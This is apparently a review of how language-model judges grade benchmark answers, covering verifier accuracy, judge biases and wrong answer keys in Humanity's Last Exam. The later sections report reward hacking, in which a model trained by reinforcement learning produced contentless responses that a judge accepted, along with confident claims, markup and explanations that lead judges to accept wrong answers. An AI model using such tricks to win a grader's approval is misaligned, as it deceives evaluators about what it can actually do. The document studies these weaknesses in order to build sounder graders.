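Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 responses, mostly from the disputed cases. The largest CompassVerifier averaged 90.8% accuracy across four subject areas, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for xVerify-8B. The smallest CompassVerifier, with 3 billion parameters, also beat both, at 85.0%.

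These results exaggerate the benefit of training, because the general models had to give a verdict without reasoning. *SCI-Verifier* reports a new test on VerifierBench in which they could reason first. Qwen2.5-72B, which had averaged about 67% in the original test, scored 82.6%, though the prompt had also changed, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5 scored 91.8%, between the largest CompassVerifier (89.9%) and SCI-Verifier-8B (93.0%). The main advantage of the trained verifiers is therefore that they are cheaper to run. However, some depend on the exact prompt they were trained with. When Liu and colleagues tried to run xVerify with the prompt from another benchmark, it failed to follow the instructions at all.

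### A model that only finds the answer

A language model can also extract only the final answer, as xFinder from the first section does, and leave the comparison to fixed rules. The evaluator then controls the tolerance exactly. The model also doesn't need to see the reference answer, which could lead it to report that answer when the response doesn't contain it.

AI4Math, a benchmark of 105 mathematics questions, adopted this design after GPT-4o proved too harsh as a judge. A language model picks out the answer, and a program puts it in a standard form (for example, by turning number words into digits) and compares it with the key. For answers that differ only in wording, such as "infinity" and "infinite", the program compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. AI4Math reports that the system recovered about 15% more correct answers than simple text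 patterns had, and that it marks a model's answers in three to five minutes instead of an hour and a half.

Embeddings are risky for science questions because "the pressure increases" and "the pressure decreases" are close in subject and wording but opposite in meaning. This design also has the parsing problems described in the previous section, since a program that can't parse the notation in the answer key will still reject a correctly extracted formula.

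### Rules first, then a judge for the rejected answers

Most errors by rule-based graders are rejections of correct answers, so some evaluators send only the rejected answers to a language-model judge. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier.

Suppose the rules accept a share r₁ of the correct answers, and the judge accepts a share r₂ of the correct answers that the rules rejected. The rules leave a share 1 − r₁ for the judge, so the combined sensitivity is

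r = r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂.

The same reasoning applies to wrong answers. If the rules accept a share f₁ of them, and the judge accepts a share f₂ of those that remain, the combined rate of false acceptance is

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂.

For example, let r₁ = 0.80, r₂ = 0.60, f₁ = 0.01 and f₂ = 0.05. Sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92, and false acceptance rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Neither rate can fall, because the judge can only add acceptances.

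Whether adding the judge makes the score more accurate depends on the model being tested. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, the rules alone give 48.4%, and adding the judge raises this to 57.6%. If its true accuracy is 20%, the rules give 16.8% and the combined grader gives 23.2%. Both scores are then off by 3.2 points, but the combined grader's is too high instead of too low.

r₂ is usually much lower than the judge's sensitivity on all answers because the rules have already accepted the easy ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted about 93% of all correct answers, but only 51% of those the rules had rejected.

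We can also check the formula against their results. In the table, the rule-based grader is Math-Verify and the judge is general-verifier, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. All values are shares of correct answers.

| Dataset | Rules alone (r₁) | Judge on rejected answers (r₂) | Combined, from the formula | Combined, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 0.951 | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
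| DeepScaleR | 0.935 | 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.953 | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.877 | 0.84 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

On average the judge adds about 6 points, and small general models used as judges added about 3. Both gains are well below the 12 points in the worked example because Math-Verify already accepts 93% of correct answers on these datasets without a judge. Adding a judge could help more in general science, where Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers. A judge that accepted 60% of the rest would raise that to 79%.

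The share of wrong answers accepted depends heavily on the judge. Huang and colleagues don't report this share, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for Skywork-OR1. The rules alone accepted about 2% of wrong answers. Adding the small DeepSeek model raised this to about 8%, while adding general-verifier raised it to only 3% or 4%. All these results take GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, so they overstate the judges' accuracy wherever the judges share GPT-4o's mistakes.

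The rules can also compensate for a weak judge. The small DeepSeek model accepted only 78% of correct MATH answers on its own, but a hybrid of the rules and this model accepted 98%, because the rules handled the simple answers that the model would have overthought.

### Judges that run computer algebra

A judge can also use a program to check the algebra. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a judge for TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. The judge goes through a solution step by step. For each calculation, it writes and runs a short script using SymPy, the algebra library from the previous section, and compares the output with the solution's result. It then marks the whole solution right or wrong.

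This judge has no reference answer. Gao and colleagues used it to choose the most promising of 50 attempts at each problem, checking each distinct solution ten times. They report an improvement of up to 22% over other ways of using extra computing time. A separate program graded the chosen answer. The method can confirm that the algebra is right, but a solution that starts from the wrong physical law can pass every algebraic check.

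The same tools could help a judge that has a reference. The language model would translate both formulas into code, including notation that an ordinary parser can't read, and SymPy would test whether they are equal. The translation would be the weak point. If the model wrote r³ where the response had r², SymPy would compare the wrong formula with the reference, even though the test itself worked correctly.

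### SCI-VerifyBench: a test made from disputed answers

SCI-VerifyBench, the test set for *SCI-Verifier*, has 500 items in each of five areas: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, a response and a label marking the response as correct or incorrect.

To build the test, the developers collected over 100,000 responses from eight language models. They also had models rewrite reference answers in forms that should be equivalent, such as 7.16 mm as 7,160 μm. Five models then judged the answers, and the developers kept only those on which the five disagreed. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher labeled each remaining item, and a third settled disagreements. For the final test, the developers chose items on which the human experts all agreed, and favored those where the experts had disagreed with the models.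 In each area, 350 items are real responses and 150 are rewritten reference answers.

About half of the items are correct, so guessing would score around 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the judges.

| Judge | Overall | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
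| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 81.2 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 |
| xVerify-8B | 75.2 | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

The benchmark's developers had removed the answers that are easy to judge, which would make up most of a normal physics benchmark. GPT-5's score of 74.6% in physics therefore does not mean that it would misjudge a quarter of the answers on a normal benchmark.

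Much of the difficulty comes from the rewritten answers. *SCI-Verifier* reports that GPT-5 scored below 50% on answers of this kind in mathematics and physics. If that refers to the 150 rewritten items in each area, GPT-5 must have been right on at least 85% of the real physics responses and 96% of the real mathematics responses, even though those were also chosen to be difficult.

Some of the rewritten answers are also debatable. The instructions for producing them list sin x ≈ x − x³/3! as an equivalent form, although it is only an approximation for small x. They also allow "polar protic solvent" for ethanol, which is one of many such solvents. One chemistry question gives a compound's systematic name and asks for its SMILES notation, and one of the rewritten answers just repeats the name, which describes the right compound but doesn't answer the question. Experts labeled the answers afterwards,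 but a judge could disagree with a label because the judge applies a stricter or looser standard.

This may have helped SCI-Verifier, which trained on other items from the same collection and could learn where its developers draw that line. Overall, it beat GPT-5 by only 34 items out of 2,500. In chemistry it did worse than both GPT-5 and the open model GPT-oss-120B, despite the paper's statement that it beat the open models in every subject. The selection also put some competitors at a disadvantage. Items were kept based on disagreements among five models, which included CompassVerifier-32B but not GPT-5, so the test contains more of CompassVerifier-32B's mistakes than a neutral selection would. On VerifyBench-Hard, a test set from other researchers, SCI-Verifier-8B scored 90.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.4%.

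### Too strict or too lenient?

The AI4Math team found that GPT-4o was far too strict as a judge when they compared its scores for three models' answers with scores given by mathematicians.

| Model tested | Score from mathematicians | Score from GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 74.28% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.52% | 59.05% |
| GPT-4o | 53.33% | 38.10% |

GPT-4o must have rejected at least 25 of the 78 answers by o3-mini that the mathematicians had accepted. It accepted 11 fewer answers by DeepSeek-R1 than the mathematicians did, so it also ranked the two models in the wrong order. The test is small, with only 105 questions and one judge, and the team didn't describe the prompt. But the gaps are too large to be disagreements over rounding.

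The judges that Huang and colleagues tested without rules also rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones, but the gap was much smaller. On Skywork-OR1, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 12% of correct answers and accepted roughly 3% of wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that judges tend to be too lenient, because most of the disputed answers they sent to human annotators turned out to be wrong. This evidence is weak, because the disputed answers may have come mostly from hard questions, where most answers are wrong anyway.

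The test results in the CompassVerifier paper show that general judges can be very strict with formulas. The paper reports accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each type of answer. We can calculate from these scores that GPT-4.1 accepted 16 of the correct formulas in VerifierBench, while CompassVerifier-32B accepted 86. At least 70 of GPT-4.1's 108 mistakes on formulas were therefore false rejections. GPT-4.1 had to answer without reasoning in this test, and a judge that can't work through the algebra may reject a formula because it looks different from the reference answer.

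Instructions can make a judge too lenient or too strict. When Laddha and colleagues told their judges to be lenient, for instance by forgiving errors, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, a drop they attribute to the model doubting correct answers. The accuracy of stronger judges such as Qwen3-14B changed very little.

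The studies disagree partly because they used different standards for what counted as correct. AI4Math relied on mathematicians, Huang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o, and Laddha and colleagues used a rule-based program. That program may reject a correct formula written in an unusual form. If a judge correctly accepts the formula, the study counts this as a false acceptance.

Whether a judge looks strict or lenient also depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are correct, as they might be in a study of strong models, it makes four false rejections for every false acceptance and would look strict. If only 20% are correct, as they might be in a study of weak models, the ratio is reversed and the same judge would look lenient.

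## Systematic errors of language-model graders

Many of a judge's mistakes depend on who wrote an answer or how it was written. These mistakes can favour one model over another, and adding more questions doesn't remove them. Much of the evidence comes from chat, where judges pick the better of two replies, and from models that are now out of date. So the size of these errors in a current science benchmark is often uncertain.

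### Judges that ignore the reference answer

A judge that is given a reference answer has usually also learned an answer to the question in training, and it may grade by that answer instead.

*Judging Against the Reference* tests this by replacing references with wrong ones. Each question comes with two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judge should accept whichever response matches the reference in its prompt, even if that reference is false. Some replacements are random answers of the same type, such as a different person's name. Others are plausible wrong answers that GPT-5 wrote. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the original references, these judges scored between 85% and 99%.

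| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 35.1% with random replacements, so it must have accepted at least 30% of the responses that contradicted the reference. Across the judges, accuracy fell most on responses that matched the false reference, because the judges often rejected these responses.

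The judges could follow the instructions, since their accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly fell when the replacement was the same wrong answer the judge had given. Accuracy fell more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which may explain why most judges did worse on science questions than on the three other datasets.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random replacements, and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss with plausible replacements to 17.8 points but raised the loss with random ones to 66.2. Changing the judge helped much more, since GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points with random replacements. By 2025 the strongest judge tested had largely overcome this problem, but evaluators who pick a cheap judge may still encounter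 it.

A judge can also be right to depart from the reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave judges deliberately wrong references. Most of the resulting acceptances were simple reasoning errors, but sometimes the judge recognised that the reference was wrong and graded the response correctly.

### Grading without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues tested how well judges grade without a reference when they can't solve the problem themselves. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. People marked 1,200 responses from six models, and five of those models then acted as judges. The table shows how closely four judges agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level).

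| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | With reference | Questions it had failed: no reference | With reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges' verdicts were little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The small Qwen model judged better with a correct reference answer than GPT-4o did without one.

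A model can write the references if people check them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, references it wrote and people checked gave an average agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references and 0.46 for none. When GPT-4o used its own unchecked answers as references on questions it had failed, its agreement was 0.13, slightly lower than with no reference on the same questions.

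Without a reference answer, most of the errors that judges make are false acceptances (see the first section). Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some of their settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed better with human judgments. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that 12 judges' ratings of chat responses clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

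A reference helps most when a question has one acceptable answer. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain was easy, because a correct answer repeated the reference. In another of the paper's experiments, judges looking for errors in summaries flagged more error-free sentences when they had a reference summary. This increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods.

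Incomplete references can make a lenient judge strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested a judge with references on 624 answers to general-knowledge questions. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the reference list was incomplete. The paper's remedy was to add a short note of facts from Wikipedia, retrieved using only the question so that the response couldn't influence the search. On new answers, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, the note reduced the average of the two error rates from 11–12% to 9–10%. The problem therefore persists in judges from 2026, and the note only partly corrects it.

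### Do judges favour related models?

Many studies report that language-model judges prefer their own responses or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's responses should win more often with any judge.

Differences in the quality of replies can greatly distort measures of a judge's bias toward its own model family, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters*. They had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of replies to chat prompts, 9,312 times in all. Judges never marked their own replies, but they did mark those of other models in their family. When the researchers compared how often a judge picked its own family with how often it picked the others, Qwen appeared to be biased by 16.0 percentage points and Yi not at all. But Qwen also wrote the best replies and Yi the worst. The researchers then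 compared different judges' verdicts on the same family. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0% support and the other judges gave it 54.4%, while Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others gave it 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 points in both cases.

The effect averaged 6.7 points across the four families, which is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a ranking of chat models. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this in a statistical model removed 61% of the effect, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

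A separate problem arises when a judge marks its own wrong answers. The judge has already got these questions wrong, so it may accept the answers because it can't recognise the right one, rather than because it favours its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, a version of Qwen2.5-7B did not favour its own wrong answers. It gave them an average 30.0% chance of being the better of two responses, compared with 36.5% for other models' wrong answers.

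Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments this way with 16 models, on tasks including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. On average, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, especially in chat. Gemma 2 9B, for example, still favoured its own weaker replies by 22.9 points.

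Other evidence is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions and found no family preference after removing differences in quality. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that even with a human-written reference, judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, though the reference narrowed the gap. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, theirs doesn't separate bias from the effect of difficult questions.

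For short science answers with a correct answer key, the bias is probably small. Evaluators can reduce it further by choosing a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. They should also avoid using the judge's own answers as references, which widened the gap in Krumdick and colleagues' tests.

### The order of two responses

When a judge compares two responses, its choice may depend on which comes first. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment picked the first response 77.8% of the time. Swapping the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 78.8% of cases when Gemma was the judge.

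Random variation alone can't explain these figures. Suppose a judge picks response X with probability p regardless of the order. Two independent verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A higher disagreement rate means that the order affects the choice.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. This cancels any advantage from coming first, but here it would also have turned more than half of the comparisons into ties. The experiment used chat prompts and older open models, so stronger judges may reverse their verdicts less often.

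The problem largely disappears when the judge checks one answer at a time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, avoids it by putting each response in its own prompt. A science judge still reads the reference and the response in some order, and that order could affect its verdicts. But every model's answers go into the same template, so no model gains from coming first.

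### Different prompts and repeated runs

Pall found that changing a judge's rounding rule moved seven of twelve models by four or more ranks (see the section on tolerances). Krumdick and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful change when they rephrased their judges' instructions. They kept the rule itself the same and took the majority of five verdicts each time, which probably made their results more stable.

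A judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a judge twice on the same 998 answers. When it could only answer right or wrong, it changed about 1.8% of its verdicts. If changes in either direction are equally likely, most cancel out, and the two scores would typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points. That is about the same as the gap between second and fourth place on Humanity's Last Exam.

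A larger difference appeared when the judge could decline to give a verdict. Under the ordinary judging prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra left 8% to 13% of answers unscored, while DeepSeek left 0.5%. In earlier tests with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers it marked "cannot judge" were correct, so counting these verdicts as wrong mostly penalises correct answers. In the paper's own grader, the judge fills in a short form with fixed options, and a program turns the completed form into a score. With the form, Terra's unscored answers fell to 0.1% and DeepSeek's scores varied slightly less between runs than with ordinary prompts, but the two models disagreed more with each other.

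A judge set to always choose the most probable next word can still produce different output from one run to the next. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a benchmark of medical image measurements, reports such differences even on identical hardware. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which word comes out as most probable, and the rest of the text may then change too. MedVision recommends publishing the saved output because another run may not reproduce it.

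Like xFinder, MedVision's judge only extracts answers. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program then checks the quote and reads the number from it. On tumour measurements, this raised the share of responses with a readable answer from 77.0% to 89.7%. For one Llama model, the share rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so almost all of that model's apparent failures were formatting problems.

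Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not the mistakes a judge makes every time. A panel of different models might remove some of these repeated mistakes, if the models make different ones. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median score from three judges by different developers, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge has less influence. *Reference-Guided Verdict* found that three judges together agreed with people better than a single judge did.

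But judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with a specialised grading model on medical conversations. Where the specialised model was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the paper's datasets, the median of the three never beat the best single judge, and it did significantly worse on a set of chemistry answers. That comparison favours the single judge, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. But Laddha and colleagues' panels (see the previous section) also gained almost nothing, so panels do little to correct systematic errors.

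### Explanations, formatting and confident claims

A judge's grade may also depend on how an answer is presented. *Judging Against the Reference* lists earlier studies in which judges favoured responses that were longer, were better formatted or expressed no doubt. Much of this evidence comes from chat, where a longer reply may be more useful. When a benchmark question has one correct answer, a long explanation shouldn't earn a wrong answer any credit.

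Huang and colleagues tested this with 471 mathematics problems. They gave judges wrong answers that came with an explanation, web-page or text markup, or a confident statement that the answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of these answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Explanation | Markup | Confident claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6 | 18.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 37.8 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
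| general-verifier (1.5B) | 28.5 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| xVerify-3B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Models specialised in mathematics were much worse judges than general models of the same size. Training a model to solve mathematics problems doesn't necessarily teach it to check whether an answer matches a reference.

The small trained verifier xVerify was among the hardest to mislead. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wording of a response has less to influence because xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Showing the judge only the extracted answer, as some evaluators do, would also keep the explanation and most of the formatting from the judge.

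### Responses with no content

Some judges accept responses that don't contain an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this by accident while using reinforcement learning to train a model, which earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its response. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens with no solution in them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

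Zhao and colleagues then tested ten contentless responses on five benchmarks, two of general reasoning and three of mathematics. The judges had the question and the correct reference answer, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table gives the percentage of these responses that each judge accepted. The second and third columns of figures give the rates on the judge's best and worst benchmarks.

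| Judge | Average | Best benchmark | Worst benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 66.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 3.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 3.9 | 22.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 0.7 | 28.2 |
| general-verifier | 9.7 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a verifier | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| The same, with truncated answers added | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

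A grader that rarely accepts contentless responses on one benchmark may accept them more often on another. On AIME competition problems, o1 accepted 0.4% of these responses and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28.2%. On school mathematics problems, o1 accepted more of them than Claude 4 Sonnet did.

These failures were hard to predict from ordinary tests. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human markers on normal responses but accepted two thirds of the contentless ones. Among the Qwen2.5 models that judged normal answers well, the larger ones, with 32 or 72 billion parameters, accepted more contentless responses than the smaller ones, with 7 or 14 billion.

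One possible cause is that the judge solves the question, finds that its result matches the reference, and accepts the response without properly checking it. Removing the question from the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on the school mathematics problems, which fits this explanation. But on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many science answers are impossible to judge without the question. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help, since it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

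Retraining the grader worked better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions off after the first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them together with 160,000 ordinary graded responses. The resulting verifier accepted 0.1% of the contentless responses and agreed with people on normal answers about as well as a verifier trained without the fragments (0.90 compared with 0.91). Training on the ordinary responses alone produced most of the improvement over the original model, reducing the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments mainly helped with the worst remaining cases, reducing the highest rate for any single response from 11.5% to 2.9%.

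A model taking a normal benchmark rarely gives such a response on purpose, but a hosting fault can cut a response off before it reaches an answer. A program could reject responses with no final answer before the judge reads them. *GPBam* checks its judges by including an essay that only repeats the facts of the case. The newest judges Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025, so the results don't show how common the problem is in the leading models of late 2026.

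### Training a model against a judge

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a judge than ordinary grading because it rewards any response that the judge accepts. In ordinary grading, a kind of response that fools the judge may be too rare to visibly affect accuracy. But if the model produces such a response once during training and earns a reward, it will produce that kind of response more often.

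Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, grading its answers either with rules alone or with the hybrid of rules and a small judge described in the previous section. The model trained with rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge raised the average to 57.3%.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the DeepSeek judge for the grading task. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But when they used it to train a model, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o, which marked the same responses as a check, accepted fewer and fewer of them. The model was producing meaningless responses that the judge accepted. The model's best benchmark average was 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone, and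 its performance later collapsed. The researchers found the same problem when they trained on general science questions.

Greater accuracy doesn't always make a judge easier to exploit. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against it, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts, with no collapse. When rules aren't enough, they recommend judges of this type, which give a verdict directly.

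A training run without problems doesn't prove that a judge is safe. The untrained DeepSeek judge caused no collapse in training, but in a separate test it accepted more than 20% of several kinds of meaningless or misleading response. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find these weaknesses, in which case a stronger model might exploit the same judge.

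## Wrong answer keys, and right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A grader that compares answers perfectly still gives wrong verdicts if the reference answer is wrong. It marks down a model that solved the problem, and it gives the point to a model that made the same mistake as the person who wrote the question.

Suppose a share w of the reference answers is wrong. Let a be the share of questions a model gets right where the reference is sound, and m the chance that its answer matches the reference where the reference is wrong. The model's score is then

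(1 − w)a + wm.

A perfect solver matches every correct reference answer and none of the wrong ones, so it scores 1 − w, where w is the fraction of references that are wrong. If w is 15%, it scores 85%. A weaker model scores slightly higher if it solves only 90% of the questions with correct references but reproduces 60% of the key's mistakes, because 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60 is 85.5%.

Checking the judge against human markers doesn't reveal errors in the answer key if the markers use the same key. They repeat its mistakes, so the judge can agree with them every time and still give the wrong score.

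### How Humanity's Last Exam gathered wrong keys

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each proposed question on several leading models of 2024 and kept it only if the models failed. Scale Labs, which built the exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions passed this check and went to expert reviewers.

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the test result doesn't show which. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer as the key. All 2,100 would pass, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000. The 3% is an illustration, but the test would multiply any small error rate by about five. With stronger models the factor would be larger, because fewer questions with correct keys would pass.

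The reviewers could have caught many of these errors, but the organisers didn't require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Prizes for the best questions also gave writers a reason to keep trying. The organisers later audited samples of the exam and paid people who reported errors.

### Chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The audit found that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

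One of its examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, and laboratories have made only five atoms of it. Theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas, some chemists argue that it is too reactive to be noble, and published surveys of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Another question asks how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring ampules to be used at once. FutureHouse traced the likely source of the confusion to a slide in an online presentation. Research agents often find the same slide and give the same answer as the key, so a model can gain the point for this question by trusting a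 misleading source.

The organisers responded by reviewing the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from this difference in counting. Scale Labs estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. It has also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that will change as people find errors.

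The organisers add that experts often disagree in difficult fields, particularly about complex health questions, which is a fair reason not to call every disputed answer wrong. But they told reviewers that questions should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer". A question on which experts disagree doesn't meet that standard, even if the key is defensible, and the grader will still mark one side of the dispute wrong.

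### Physics, and a question with two standard answers

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically meaningless. The sample isn't random, because they picked text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and weren't multiple choice. Even for questions of this kind, 16 out of 99 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

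They also dropped some questions that had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of loading cycles it survives before it breaks from fatigue. To answer, the model has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. Stress in Basquin's law varies as a power of the number of cycles, so with an exponent of −0.1, which is typical for metals, going from 10⁶ to 10⁷ cycles lowers the stress by about 21%. No reasonable numerical tolerance would cover that difference, so a model that chose 10⁶ would lose the point without having made a mistake.

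### Repairing the exam

In February 2026 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the whole exam. The team divided each of the 2,500 items into the question, the final answer and the worked solution, and outside experts checked all three parts. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and the team could send a question back for another check if strong models kept failing it. Staff experts then made the decision, accepting 668 items without changes.

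For faulty items that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction that kept the question's purpose. Language models generated more proposals, and the staff experts chose or combined proposals to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain, often because the experts couldn't agree or the question needed specialists the team didn't have.

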